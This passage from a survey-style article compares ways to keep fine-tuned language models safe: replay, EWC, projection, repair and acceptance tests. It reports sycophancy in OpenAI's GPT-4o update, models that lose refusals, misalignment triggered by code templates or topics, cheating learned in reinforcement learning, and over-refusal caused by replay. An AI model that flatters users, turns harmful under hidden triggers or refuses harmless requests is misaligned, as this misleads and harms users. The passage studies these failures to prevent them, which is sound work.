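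Preventive steering failed in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues used reinforcement learning to train Qwen2.5-3B on the GSM8K maths problems, which raised its accuracy from 66.3% to 90.7%. When they added the "evil" vector during training, accuracy barely changed, at 66.0%, with a weak vector and fell to 38.3% with a strong one. In reinforcement learning the model learns from its own answers, and the vector probably made those answers too poor to learn from. Accuracy was 87.7% with the KL penalty, 91.0% with inoculation prompting and 91.3% with random harmless data. They did not test selected data in this experiment.

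Kaczér and colleagues conclude that selected harmless data work best overall. Their experiments support this for the 7B model, but less clearly for Qwen2.5-32B. With 5% selected data, 4.5% of the larger model's general answers were still misaligned, compared with 0.6% under preventive steering and 30.3% with no defence. Raising the share of selected data to 20% lowered this to 0.8%. Preventive steering also interfered much more with what the larger model was being trained to do, cutting bad answers in the trained field from 44.4% to 13.1%, while 20% selected data left them at 40.5%.

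Each of the misalignment rates comes from a single run, and Kaczér and colleagues chose the strength of each defence using results on the same datasets and questions, which probably makes all the defences look somewhat better than they are. Differences in response length may also have affected the rates, because the harmless and harmful examples came from different sources. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) found that a few good examples seemed to correct misaligned models almost at once, but that differences in response length explained most of the effect.

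### Keeping refusals while a model learns a task

The more common problem is that a model becomes less likely to refuse harmful requests while learning an ordinary task. Alssum and colleagues gave Llama-2-7B safety training and then fine-tuned it on maths problems, movie-review sentiment or Python programming. In each cell of the table, the first figure is the percentage of harmful requests that the model answered harmfully, averaged over three test sets, and the second is its score on the new task.

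| Method | Maths | Sentiment | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 66.0 / 24.8 | 6.2 / 95.4 | 46.4 / 20.7 |
| EWC | 44.8 / 23.8 | 1.6 / 92.2 | 8.7 / 8.5 |
| Merging after training | 16.0 / 22.8 | 2.2 / 90.4 | 9.3 / 14.6 |
| A-GEM | 0.9 / 22.6 | 1.6 / 95.4 | 0.4 / 20.7 |
| DER | 0.5 / 22.0 | 0.7 / 94.4 | 0.5 / 18.9 |

The two methods that use stored safety examples, A-GEM and DER, brought harmful answers below 2% on every task and lost at most 2.8 points of task performance. They needed only 5% as many safety examples as task examples.

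EWC did badly on both measures. Two-thirds of the damage remained after maths training, and the programming score fell by more than half. The weak protection fits Wiest's finding that EWC gives little weight to answers the model already produces with high confidence, such as well-trained refusals. A different penalty strength might have improved the result on one of the tasks, but no single change would fix both, because EWC gave too little protection on maths and allowed too little learning on code.

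The merging method, MagMax, works on finished weights. For each weight, it compares the change from safety training with the total change after both stages of training, keeps the larger, and adds a scaled version to the base model. It preserved safety better than EWC on maths, but less well than both replay methods on every task, and on most tasks it reduced performance at least as much as they did.

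Alssum and colleagues prefer DER to A-GEM, although A-GEM looks slightly better in the table, because DER held up better when the task data contained harmful examples. When these made up a tenth of the training set, the harmful-answer rate rose to 7–17% under A-GEM and 2–6% under DER. DER also worked in other model families. On maths, it reduced harmful answers from 83.7% to 7.1% in Mistral-7B, while the maths score fell from 49.8% to 48.2%. In Gemma-2B, harmful answers fell from 78.8% to 4.0% and the maths score rose slightly.

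Replay may have the side effect of making models refuse harmless requests. In the runs with some harmful data, DER models refused 9% to 16% of harmless requests that sounded dangerous, compared with about 1% after ordinary fine-tuning. The ordinary models answered nearly everything, so their low rate doesn't show that they could tell harmless requests from harmful ones. Alssum and colleagues think the extra safety data made the DER models oversensitive. But DER preserves the original model's outputs, so it may have kept refusals that were already there. We can't tell without the model's refusal rate before fine-tuning.

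*Beyond Average Safety* (2026) proposes a constraint on damage that an average over stored examples would hide. The method measures how much fine-tuning has lowered the likelihood of the right response to each safety example. It then applies a chance constraint, which limits how often an unacceptable loss may occur.

### Constrained retraining compared with repair

A developer who discovers the damage only after training can rerun the fine-tuning with a constraint or repair the finished model. Seth and colleagues compared these options on the same models and data. One repair adds a safety vector to the weights. Another, called unlearning, trains the damaged model further to make harmful answers less likely. The table shows the average refusal score on harmful requests, where 1 means the model refuses all of them.

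| Model and task data | Before fine-tuning | After fine-tuning | Weight arithmetic | Unlearning | Constrained retraining |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B, maths | 0.803 | 0.775 | 0.967 | 0.937 | 0.937 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, legal | 0.803 | 0.519 | 0.728 | 0.828 | 0.936 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, code | 0.803 | 0.511 | 0.711 | 0.986 | 0.950 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, code | 0.781 | 0.136 | 0.680 | 0.991 | 0.890 |

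Weight arithmetic was enough when the damage was mild. In the other three cases, constrained retraining scored 21 to 24 points higher. Unlearning did even better on code, so these results do not show that preventing damage always works better than undoing it.

These figures also overstate what a typical method achieves, because Seth and colleagues list only the best result of each kind. Several other constrained methods hardly improved on ordinary fine-tuning and did not transfer between model families. Each figure comes from one run. Most of the final scores are above the original model's, which may partly reflect excessive refusal. On maths and law, the best constrained methods raised task scores by 8.9 and 10.1 points over the damaged models, so they had not simply made the models useless. A repair method called SCRUB, by contrast, reduced maths accuracy to zero.

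Choosing carefully which layers to repair can improve the result. After Llama-3.2-3B was trained on medical data, SafeMerge restored only the layers whose changes fitted poorly with the safety-related directions, which took 4.3 seconds. It raised AdvBench refusals from 81.5% to 92.0%, while weight arithmetic raised them to 86.5%. The two methods did equally well on HarmBench. With SafeMerge, medical accuracy ended at 53.1%, slightly above the original 52.5%. Another method, RESTA, lowered both AdvBench refusals and medical accuracy.

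Repairs can also miss damage that general safety data do not cover. In Seth and colleagues' credit-risk assistant, a repair raised the general refusal rate to 93.5%, above its original level. But the refusal rate for unfair lending requests recovered to only 4.2%, half its original level, and 91.7% of responses still used protected traits to justify decisions.

*Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) tested a repair called SafeLoRA on four models and four tasks. SafeLoRA compares each LoRA update with the difference between the weights of a safety-trained model and its base model. If their directions differ enough, it keeps only the part of the update that fits the direction of safety training.

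On maths, ordinary LoRA gave Llama-3.1-8B an accuracy of 68.5% and a harmful-answer rate of 6.9%. The most accurate SafeLoRA version more than halved the harmful-answer rate, to 3.2%, and lowered accuracy only slightly, to 67.8%. The safest version reduced harmful answers further, to 2.5%, but accuracy fell to 49.7%. On science questions, SafeLoRA made Qwen3-8B worse on both measures, whether Vishnubhotla and colleagues picked the most accurate version or the safest one. Because the same repair can either reduce harmful answers with little loss of accuracy or make the model worse, a developer has to test the repaired model.

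The choice of test also matters. After multiple-choice training, Qwen3-4B answered many harmful requests with a single letter, and the automatic judge labelled many of these answers unsafe. The measured harmful-answer rate was 48.7%. A developer who relied on that judge would have been right to reject the model for general use, but for the wrong reason. They might then have tried to repair the model's refusals, when the training had instead damaged its ability to write an answer.

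### Who can use each method

Companies that fine-tune models for customers control the training run, so they can apply a constraint even though the customers supply the data. *HyperSafe* (2026) points out that training-time defences are hard to apply to models that have already been released. An organisation that downloads such a model has the weights, so it can test and repair the model, while a customer who can only send requests to a model can test it and decline to use it.

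Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, studied repairs to models that other people had trained. They extracted a safety direction from an original instruction-trained model and turned it into a small, removable patch for related public models. Across eight relatives of Llama-3.2-1B, safety scores averaged 4.9 points below the original's, and the patch raised them by about 8.5 points, more than making up the loss. General knowledge and reasoning scores were 9.5 points below the original's, and the patch changed them little. In a family of Qwen models, where the main damage was excessive refusal, the patch recovered only about 36% of the overall loss.

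Most constraints add little computing time. Kaczér and colleagues estimate that scoring 10,000 harmless examples takes 0.7 hours on one graphics processor, and those scores could be reused across 100 fine-tuning runs that take about 80 hours in total. Adding 5% more data also makes each run about 5% longer. Preventive steering needs less than an hour of preparation.

The main drawback of an acceptance test is that a rejection wastes the training. A developer can sometimes avoid this by testing several saved versions from one run. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that harmfulness usually rose in the first one or two passes through the training data and then fell, while task accuracy generally kept improving, so a later version may pass even if an earlier one fails. The extra tests would have to share an error budget.

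### What follows without a direct comparison

A literature search found no study that applied a constraint and an acceptance test to the same updates, separately and together. Such a study would need to train each update with and without the constraint, then report what users would get in each case, with and without the test. Chittepu and colleagues came closest, but the test never rejected a candidate in their repeated runs.

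Suppose a developer had tested Alssum and colleagues' models and accepted only those with a harmful-answer rate of at most 5%. By the published rates, all three ordinary models would have failed, the sentiment model narrowly, so the developer would have gained nothing on any task. All the A-GEM and DER models would have passed and kept most of their task performance. Here the constraint made the update possible, and the test would only have confirmed that it was safe enough.

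A developer who trusted the EWC penalty alone would have deployed a maths model that answered 44.8% of harmful requests harmfully. The test would have rejected that model and the EWC programming model, and accepted the sentiment model. Testing after a constraint is therefore most useful when the developer does not know how well the constraint works on the task. That will often be the case, because the methods performed so unevenly across tasks and models.

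A simple calculation shows when a constraint is worth its cost. Suppose that a share $f$ of ordinary updates fail the test and that each of the others brings a gain $g$. Suppose also that a constraint prevents all the failures but gives up a share $c$ of the gain. If the test makes no mistakes, the average gains are

$$\text{test alone: }(1-f)g,\qquad \text{constraint alone: }(1-c)g.$$

Testing alone preserves more learning than a constraint when $f$, the share of ordinary updates that fail the test, is smaller than $c$, the share of learning lost to the constraint. In Kaczér and colleagues' experiments with the 7B model, the KL penalty lost roughly half of the learning, so it would be worth using on every update only if at least about half of ordinary updates failed. Using selected harmless data lost almost none, so it would be worthwhile even if failures were rare. A constraint like this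 removes the need to choose between safety and learning, at least on the tasks they tried.

For an expensive constraint, the developer can train without it first and add it only after a failure. The average gain is then

$$(1-f)g+f(1-c)g=(1-fc)g.$$

Cao and colleagues found serious damage from maths training in one of eight models. If the test rejected updates at that rate ($f=1/8$) and the constraint halved the gain ($c=1/2$), the test alone would keep 88% of the possible gain and the constraint alone 50%. Using the constraint only to retrain rejected updates would keep 94%, but would require a second training run for one update in eight.

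The fallback works only if the test that triggers it detects the side effect. A developer who gave the credit-risk assistant only a lenient general test would never have tried a constraint, because the assistant would have passed. Using a constraint from the start might have reduced the damage to fair-lending behaviour, but only if the constraint covered that behaviour or something closely connected to it in the weights.

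## What happens when inputs or the model change

A constraint protects behaviour on its reference data, and an acceptance test measures behaviour on its test data. Both become less reliable under distribution shift, when users send inputs that differ from those used to build or test an update. The model can also change, over a long training run or through later updates.

When only the mix of inputs changes, an exact constraint is more reliable than a test of the model's average score. Suppose a model refuses 99% of harmful requests in English and 60% in Hindi. On a test set that is nine-tenths English, it scores 95%. If half the requests later arrive in Hindi, the rate drops to about 80%, even though the model hasn't changed. A constraint that fixed the model's output on every sampled request would hold for any mixture of those requests, because it applies to each one separately. Neither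 the constraint nor the test covers requests unlike any in its sample.

Filtering changes after the fact has the advantage when the model changes during training, because many built-in constraints rely on an estimate that the algorithm made at the start.

### How a harmless start can bend towards damage

Springer and colleagues argue that such estimates can go out of date within a single training run. Their theorem is about gradient flow, an idealised form of training with infinitely small steps, in which the weights move against the gradient $g$ of the new task's loss.

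Let $F$ be the Fisher information matrix for a set of safety examples. The eigenvectors with the largest eigenvalues are the sensitive directions, and the projector $\Pi$ keeps only the part of a vector that lies along them. The theorem needs three conditions at the original weights $\theta_0$:

1. Safety depends on a few directions. Each has an eigenvalue of at least $\lambda$, and the remaining eigenvalues add up to no more than a small number $\varepsilon$.
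2. Training starts almost at right angles to those directions, so $\|\Pi g\|\le\varepsilon$.
3. The path bends towards them, so $\|F^{1/2}\,\Pi\,(\nabla g)\,g\|\ge\gamma$ for some positive $\gamma$.

The matrix $\nabla g$ contains the second derivatives of the new task's loss, so $(\nabla g)\,g$ describes how the gradient turns as the weights move. For a short training time $t$,

$$\theta(t)-\theta_0=-t\,g+\frac{t^2}{2}(\nabla g)\,g+O(t^3).$$

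By condition 2, the term in $t$ has almost no sensitive part. By condition 3, the term in $t^2$ does. The movement along the sensitive directions, weighted by how sensitive they are, is therefore at least

$$\frac{\gamma}{2}t^2-\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}}\,\varepsilon t-O(t^3),$$

where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue. Close to the original weights, the damage to safety is about half the square of this movement. Once the $t^2$ term dominates, that gives $\gamma^2t^4/8$, so doubling the training time multiplies the drift by four and the damage by sixteen. Springer and colleagues suggest that this is why safety can seem to fail suddenly.

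Suppose a model has two weights, $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$, and only $\theta_1$ affects refusals. The safety loss is $50\,\theta_1^2$, and the new task's loss is $-\theta_2+0.2\,\theta_1\theta_2$. At the starting point $(0,0)$ the gradient is $(0,-1)$, so training at first moves only $\theta_2$. As $\theta_2$ grows, the product term causes training to lower $\theta_1$ too. By $t=1$, $\theta_1$ has reached about $-0.1$ and the safety loss is 0.5. By $t=2$, $\theta_1$ is about $-0.4$ and the safety loss is about 8.

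The proof establishes the $t^2$ drift but not, in general, the $t^4$ damage, because its estimate of the damage leaves out terms of order $t^3$, which can be larger than $t^4$ when $t$ is small. The result also covers only early training on tasks that meet condition 3, which Springer and colleagues could not check because the second derivatives of a large model take too much computation. Not every real run shows the damage, which they call inevitable under these conditions. For example, Llama-3.2-3B had a harmfulness score of 1.10 after LoRA training on dialogue summaries, compared with 1.11 before.

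Experiments by Springer and colleagues support condition 1. They computed gradients for 100 safe answers, compressed the gradients to 4,096 dimensions, and found that a few eigenvalues dominated in every kind of weight matrix. Their measure of overlap identified most of the dangerous datasets under full fine-tuning, but it missed the 100 Alpaca examples chosen for their similarity to harmful data. They did not track safety during a run, so they have no direct evidence for the fourth-power curve, and they did not train any model with a projector.

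### Projecting at every step

Springer and colleagues conclude that null-space projection gives only temporary protection, but their theorem describes training without a projector. If the algorithm removes the part of every step that lies along the original sensitive directions, the weights never move in those directions, regardless of the curvature of the new task's loss, so $\theta_1$ in the example would stay at zero.

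The remaining risk is that the sensitive directions change as the weights move. Suppose the safety loss is $50(\theta_1-0.1\,\theta_2^2)^2$. At the starting point only $\theta_1$ matters, so a fixed projector holds $\theta_1$ at zero and lets $\theta_2$ move. But the safe weights now lie on a curve, and the model leaves it as $\theta_2$ changes. The safety loss is 0.5 when $\theta_2$ reaches 1 and 8 when it reaches 2, and 8 is also the loss without any projector in the first example. If the algorithm recomputed the projector at every step, the model would stay close to the curve. Springer and colleagues accept that continually updated projectors are an exception.

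They also prove a limit on the turning:

$$\|\Pi(\theta)-\Pi(\theta_0)\|\le\frac{2L}{\Lambda}\,\|\theta-\theta_0\|$$

Here $L$ limits how fast $F$ changes as the weights move, and $\Lambda$ is the gap between the smallest sensitive eigenvalue and the largest of the others. A fixed projector is therefore a reasonable approximation for a small update but becomes less accurate over a long training run. Turning can also reduce the damage from training. If the sign of the 0.2 in the example were reversed, ordinary training would bend along the safe curve and do almost no damage, so the version of the theorem that allows for turning requires the bend in the training path to outweigh the turning.

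With an exact null space, the training path can turn without changing the model's outputs on the reference inputs, because every layer keeps its old output on them. AlphaEdit also computes each weight change with a formula instead of following a training path, so its inexact null space is a better explanation than turning for its collapse over thousands of edits. Niu and colleagues' method is more vulnerable to turning, because it follows gradients with a fixed projector and treats small eigenvalues as zero.

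Among soft constraints, EWC has the same weakness as a fixed projector because it keeps using Fisher values from the original weights. A KL penalty or replay measures the current model's outputs at every step, so it responds to any change that affects its own data. Alssum and colleagues' two replay methods succeeded, which is hard to reconcile with Springer and colleagues' claim that no existing defence can detect the effect.

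### How much sensitivity changes in a real run

In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2026) measured these sensitivities before and after fine-tuning. They gave Llama-3.1-8B extra safety training on 256 examples, after which it answered none of their harmful requests. Full fine-tuning on 100 Alpaca examples for about 25 steps then raised the harmful-answer rate to 85.7%. In a version trained on about 10,000 safety examples, the rate rose from zero to 59.6%. The fine-tuning was harsh enough to lower the first model's MMLU score from 66.5% to 52.5%.

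Researchers measured the sharpness of each block of weights by its largest Fisher eigenvalue, which shows how strongly refusals react to a change in the most sensitive direction. Safety training had reduced sharpness about a hundredfold in most layers. During fine-tuning, sharpness kept falling in the middle layers but rose 11.2-fold in one matrix in the last layer. In a comparison model trained on science questions, sensitivity for that skill rose only 1.2-fold in the same matrix. An EWC penalty based on Fisher values from before such a run would be far too weak on changes to the last layer by the end.

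Sharpness measures the size of the sensitivity, not its direction, so this result doesn't tell us how far the sensitive directions turned. The result also doesn't fit the theorem well, because the predicted damage depends on sensitivity at the original weights, which safety training had made small.

Another result fits the theorem better. Guo and colleagues picked the 100 Alpaca examples whose gradients conflicted least with safety at the start of training. Training on them still raised the harmful-answer rate of the model with 256 safety examples to 54.2%, less than the 83.0% reached with random examples.

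Guo and colleagues argue that the fine-tuned model still recognises harmful requests, but that training disturbs the step from recognition to refusal, which they call routing. This agrees with Cao and colleagues' probes. When Guo and colleagues made every answer begin with an apology, the harmful-answer rate fell from 85.7% to 34.9% in one model and from 59.6% to 2.1% in the other, without changing the weights. Copying the last layer's signal from the safe model into the fine-tuned one restored 96.9% of its preference for refusal words. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because that signal almost completely determines the next word.

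LoRA gave less protection in longer training runs. In the model with 10,000 safety examples, 11.0% of answers were harmful after LoRA training on 100 Alpaca examples, and 31.2% were after 5,000. In the model with 256 safety examples, the rates were 24.5% and 58.8%. LoRA restricts the form of an update without using any safety data, so these results may not apply to constraints built to protect refusals. They do suggest that a developer should not judge a constraint by a trial run much shorter than the real one.

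### An edit made in one language

Inputs also change when users ask in another language. Verma, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *On the Geometric Bottlenecks of Cross-Lingual Knowledge Editing*, edited facts in Llama-3.1-8B in English and tested them in five languages. The table gives AlphaEdit's efficacy on CounterFact, followed by the share of an English edit that reaches the same fact in another language. They measured that share with Meng and colleagues' single-fact formula.

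| Language of the question | AlphaEdit's efficacy | Share of an edit that arrives |
|---|---|---|
| English | 97.0% | 1 |
| German | 89.6% | 0.212 |
| Chinese | 57.9% | 0.086 |
| Hindi | 58.7% | 0.025 |
| Urdu | 54.1% | 0.015 |

Random ranking would score about 50%, so the edits may have achieved little in Chinese, Hindi and Urdu.

The share comes directly from the editing formula. If an edit changes the output for the English key $k_1$ by $r_1$, it changes the output for the other language's key $k_2$ by $\alpha r_1$, where

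$$\alpha=\frac{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_2}{k_1^{\top}C^{-1}k_1}.$$

$C$ summarises the keys in ordinary text, as in the Space Needle edit. A small $\alpha$ means the model represents the two versions of the subject very differently.

Even a large $\alpha$ would not be enough, because the other language needs a different change, $r_2$. Let $b\,r_1$ be the part of $r_2$ that points along $r_1$, and $r_2^{\perp}$ the part at right angles to it. The squared error, relative to the size of the edit, is

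$$(b-\alpha)^2+\frac{\|r_2^{\perp}\|^2}{\|r_1\|^2}.$$

For Hindi, the two terms are roughly 0.04 and 0.81, and strengthening the signal can reduce only the first. Verma and colleagues confirmed this by retraining some layers to represent facts similarly across languages. The share that reached Hindi rose from 0.025 to 0.618, but the single-fact method's efficacy there rose only from 49.6% to 50.2%. Urdu improved by 12.5 points, while German got 11.5 points worse. The retraining also lowered accuracy on a multilingual reasoning benchmark by 4 to 8 points in every language.

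These experiments show a wanted change failing to spread, not damage to protected behaviour, and none of the edits involved safety. Verma and colleagues warn that a safety correction could fail in the same way, and they recommend testing edits in every language in which developers deploy the model. AlphaEdit would have passed an English-only acceptance test with a score of 97%. Adding questions in Hindi would reveal the problem with little extra work, but fixing it would take separate edits or a better method.

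### What a test result covers

The statistics behind an acceptance test apply only to the population that developers drew the test items from. A larger sample makes the estimate for that population more precise but gives no information about other populations. Some fine-tuned models misbehave only on inputs that resemble their training data, and a general test may contain no such inputs.

Jean Feng, in *Learning how to approve updates to machine learning algorithms in non-stationary settings*, measures the gap between two populations $Q_1$ and $Q_2$ as

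$$\sup_{f}\big|\,\mathbb{E}_{Q_1}[\ell(f)]-\mathbb{E}_{Q_2}[\ell(f)]\,\big|,$$

which is the largest difference in average loss $\ell$ that any of the models $f$ under consideration could show. If this gap is at most $V$, a model's loss in use is at most $V$ higher than in the test population. A comparison between two models can be off by $2V$, because one may get worse while the other improves. With a gap of three points, a candidate that is truly five points better in the test population could be one point worse in use.

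Feng assumes that the patient population changes by a limited amount between periods. In each period, a manufacturer proposes a new model, an approval policy sets how much to rely on each model proposed so far, and then a batch of labelled cases arrives. The policy can also abstain, for example by referring a patient to a doctor, for a fixed penalty $\delta$.

Feng's method, learning-to-approve, runs several approval strategies side by side, ranging from never using any model to approving each one immediately. After every period, it multiplies each strategy's weight by $e^{-\eta\ell}$, where $\ell$ is the strategy's latest loss and $\eta$ sets the speed of adjustment, and then rescales the weights to add up to one. Feng proves an upper limit on the method's expected average loss, and developers can set this limit to $\delta$ plus a margin they choose. In the simulations the margin was 60%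 of $\delta$, so the method could do considerably worse than always abstaining and still meet the guarantee.

In one simulation, the patient population shifted whenever a series of ordinary t-tests approved a new model. The tests performed badly because each approved model was then used on patients unlike those in its test. The same tests did well when the population was stable. A more cautious strategy had the opposite results. Learning-to-approve, which had 12 strategies to choose from, matched or beat the best fixed strategy in all four simulated settings.

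Feng also used ten years of intensive-care records to predict which patients would die in hospital. The loss of a model that was never updated rose from 0.08 to 0.10. Approving every retrained model without a test gave an average loss of 0.075, slightly better than the figure of about 0.08 for repeated t-tests and learning-to-approve, but Feng still considers blind approval too risky. In predicting star ratings from Yelp reviews, repeated t-tests did best, and the average error of an unchanged model rose from 0.85 to 1.15 stars. The developers in these experiments were simulated, and the models were much smaller than today's language models. But the results undermine the common assumption about acceptance tests that keeping the current model is always safe, because a model can get worse without being updated.

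### When an accepted change alters its own test

An update can itself change the data a model receives. Doctors who come to trust a diagnostic program may change how they treat patients, which changes the data the next version depends on. The problem is greater for self-evolving agents, AI systems that revise their own instructions and tools, because they also generate much of the data used to judge those revisions.

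Sengupta (2026), in *Self-Evolving Agents with Anytime-Valid Certificates*, extends Wu and colleagues' Statistical Gödel Machine to this case. The language model's weights stay fixed, and only the instructions and software around it change. The certificate is a record of each decision and the evidence for it, and "anytime-valid" means that the statistics allow for looking at the results after every round. The agent runs the old and new versions on the same tasks and accepts the change only if

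$$\text{lower bound on the gain}-s\,W_1\ge-\text{tolerance}.$$

$W_1$ is the average amount by which scores would have to move to turn one version's distribution of scores into the other's, and $s$ measures how strongly a change in the agent affects the conditions it will meet. If the lower bound is three points and $W_1$ is ten points, the change passes with $s=0.2$, because subtracting $sW_1$ from the lower bound leaves one point. With $s=0.5$ and no tolerance, it fails by two points.

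Developers have to choose $s$ themselves because no method estimates it with a guarantee while the agent is running. The correction is also crude because $W_1$ compares scores, not inputs. A better version has different scores, so the formula subtracts part of every true improvement. If $s$ is 1 or more, no improvement could pass a test with zero tolerance.

Sengupta conjectures, but does not prove, that the guarantee holds for the whole loop. When an agent breaks a theorem's assumptions, the proof no longer applies, but the conclusion may still be true. Sengupta cites a 2020 theorem by Perdomo and colleagues, which shows that repeated retraining converges if a model's influence on its own data is weak enough and its loss function has a suitable shape. It is unknown whether large language models meet these conditions.

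The experiments provide little evidence about the correction. The test had one live run, on 52 software-repair tasks, and accepted no changes, so the agent used the control configuration throughout. The agent solved 36 tasks, compared with 29 in a separate control run. This difference was due to chance, which is a good reason to distrust comparisons based on single runs. Sengupta left the test out of the full system because one round took about 90 minutes, while all the other components together took seven.

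### Recomputing, retesting, monitoring and rolling back

Recomputing a constraint keeps its estimate of the sensitive directions up to date, which helped BetaEdit keep working longer than AlphaEdit. But it also makes the model's current behaviour the new standard. If the refusal rate has fallen from 95% to 90%, a constraint based on the current weights preserves the 90% rate. Small losses can then add up, as they do when a test compares each new version only with the one it would replace. Dark experience replay avoids this by comparing the current model's outputs with stored outputs from the original model.

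Fresh test data let developers check new kinds of input without changing the model. Developers have to collect the data from current use and label them, and the test still can't cover a shift that begins after deployment. Sengupta's system also compares scores on a small set of past tasks with the best earlier scores on those tasks. This protects old abilities but doesn't detect problems with new inputs.

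Monitoring a model in use covers the inputs that matter, but it finds a failure only after users have encountered it. Small declines in performance also take time to detect. With 75 labelled cases per period, as in Feng's simulations, an error rate of 10% has a standard error of about 3.5 points, so a three-point rise could go unnoticed for several periods. Labels can also be hard to get. A hospital learns whether a patient survived, but a chatbot developer needs a grader to decide whether an answer was harmful.

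Rollback restores the earlier weights, which removes an update's side effects along with its gains. It helps when the update caused the failure, but if the inputs have changed, the old model may do no better, as the hospital records show.

Repairing a modified model can sometimes keep more of the gain. In Guo and colleagues' experiments, after models were trained on 100 examples, further training on 10 safety examples brought harmful answers back to zero. After training on 5,000 examples, 50 safety examples were enough to restore refusals. General scores mostly held steady, but one Llama model's accuracy on the BoolQ reading questions fell by 10.6 points.

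## Failures that neither safeguard notices

Retesting, repair and rollback help only once someone notices that an update has gone wrong. A failure can get past both a constraint and a test because nobody measured the behaviour, or because the failure is rare, appears only in certain contexts, or does no harm until something else changes.

### The sycophantic update to GPT-4o

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the update passed the company's review.

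The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and users sometimes prefer agreeable answers. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together had weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's automated tests generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had not told them to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about changes in tone and style. None of the tests OpenAI used to decide whether to release a model measured sycophancy, although the company had discussed the risk and was already researching related problems such as emotional reliance. OpenAI weighed the good results against the testers' impressions and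 released the model.

A larger user trial would not have helped, because the trial measured whether users liked the answers, which is also what training had rewarded. A constraint that protected refusals or factual knowledge would probably have missed the problem too, because a sycophantic model can still refuse harmful requests and get its facts right.

By 27 April, two days after the release was complete, OpenAI could see from early use that something was wrong. It changed the model's standing instructions that night, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI promised to change training and the standing instructions to steer the model away from sycophancy. In the fuller account, it said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process. It also committed to blocking releases over problems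 such as deception or personality, even when the only evidence is testers' impressions, and planned an optional early trial for users who want to give direct feedback.

The new tests cover sycophancy, but the next failure may be in a behaviour they don't measure. Developers can also miss a failure in a behaviour they do measure if they look only at an average, as happened when Hamm and Zhang's accepted prompts lost performance in some maths categories.

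### Rare failures and the 3/n rule

Suppose a model fails on a share $p$ of inputs, and a developer checks $n$ independent answers and finds no failures. A clean result like this has probability $(1-p)^n$. The highest failure rate that would still give a clean result 5% of the time is

$$p = 1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{\ln 20}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

If $n$ answers contain no failures, the true failure rate could still be up to about $3/n$, at 95% confidence. After 300 answers without a failure, the rate could still be 1%, and ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 such answers.

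Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* (2025) describes a version of Llama-3.2-1B fine-tuned on medical advice, 5% of which was bad. When the model was asked about an unrelated marriage problem, about 1 answer in 10,000 was harmful. A test of 1,000 answers would have had a 90% chance of finding no harmful ones.

A rare failure can still matter. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time of the GPT-4o update. If each asked one question a week, a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 50,000 failures a week. A penalty on the average change in a model's answers gives little protection against failures this rare, because they contribute very little to the average.

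The $3/n$ rule assumes that the test inputs are a random sample of the inputs that matter. Testing a thousand answers to one question bounds the failure rate only for that question. The rule also requires the grader to detect every failure. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that automatic judges of harm and of compliance could lead to different conclusions about the same fine-tuned models.

A clean result also applies only to the version the developer tested. Goodfire gave the small model OLMo-2-1B the same harmful request 50,000 times, 5% of the way through a reinforcement learning run. The model refused every time, so its failure rate on that request was probably below 0.006%. By the end of the run, it complied 1% of the time.

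### Misalignment that depends on the context

A failure can be common and still go unnoticed if it appears only on certain kinds of input. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional misalignment*, studied three remedies for emergent misalignment: mixing good data with the bad, training on good data afterwards, and inoculation prompting. All three made models look aligned, or nearly so, on standard questions, but the models still gave broadly harmful answers when a prompt resembled their training data.

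For the first remedy, Dubiński and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked eight general questions, such as how to make money quickly, and sampled 100 answers to each from three separately trained models per mixture. They then repeated the questions with a coding-style prompt, in which they asked the model to fill in a template and write its answer as a Python string. The table shows the share of misaligned answers.

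| Model | Standard questions, up to 90% insecure code | Coding-style prompt, 20% insecure code | Coding-style prompt, 90% insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | below 0.4% | 22.3% | 25.0% |
| GPT-4.1 | below 2.1% | 31.2% | 43.3% |

An acceptance test that used only the standard questions would have passed the GPT-4o models under almost any reasonable limit. But with the coding-style prompt, more than a fifth of the answers were misaligned, even though four-fifths of the training data were good. Some misalignment remained when insecure code was only 5% of the mixture. On some questions, the rate peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares, so diluting the bad data does not reduce misalignment on every question.

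A topic can also trigger misaligned answers. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of which were fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient. The model gave no misaligned answers to the general questions. But when they changed a question about boredom on a road trip to one about boredom on a fishing trip, 8.7% of the answers were misaligned. For a question about making money quickly in the maritime industry, 4.3% were.

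Dubiński and colleagues suggest that training on bad examples both shifts a model's general behaviour and teaches it behaviour tied to features of the examples, such as code templates. Good data in a different format counteract the general shift but do little to change the behaviour tied to the template. This is a hypothesis, though it fits all three remedies.

Training on good data afterwards worked much better than mixing. GPT-4o models trained on insecure code and then on 10,000 good conversations gave almost no misaligned answers to standard questions. With the coding-style prompt, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times the rate without it but far below the 22.3% from mixing. A developer would then be concerned mostly with rare failures, which can only be detected with a large test as well as the right prompt.

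More of the problem remained in a more realistic case, a 2025 study by MacDiarmid and colleagues that Dubiński and colleagues cite. The models in that study had learned to cheat during reinforcement learning. Safety training on chat-style prompts removed their misalignment in chat-style tests, but up to 70% of it remained in some tests where the models acted as agents.

### When an inoculation prompt becomes a trigger

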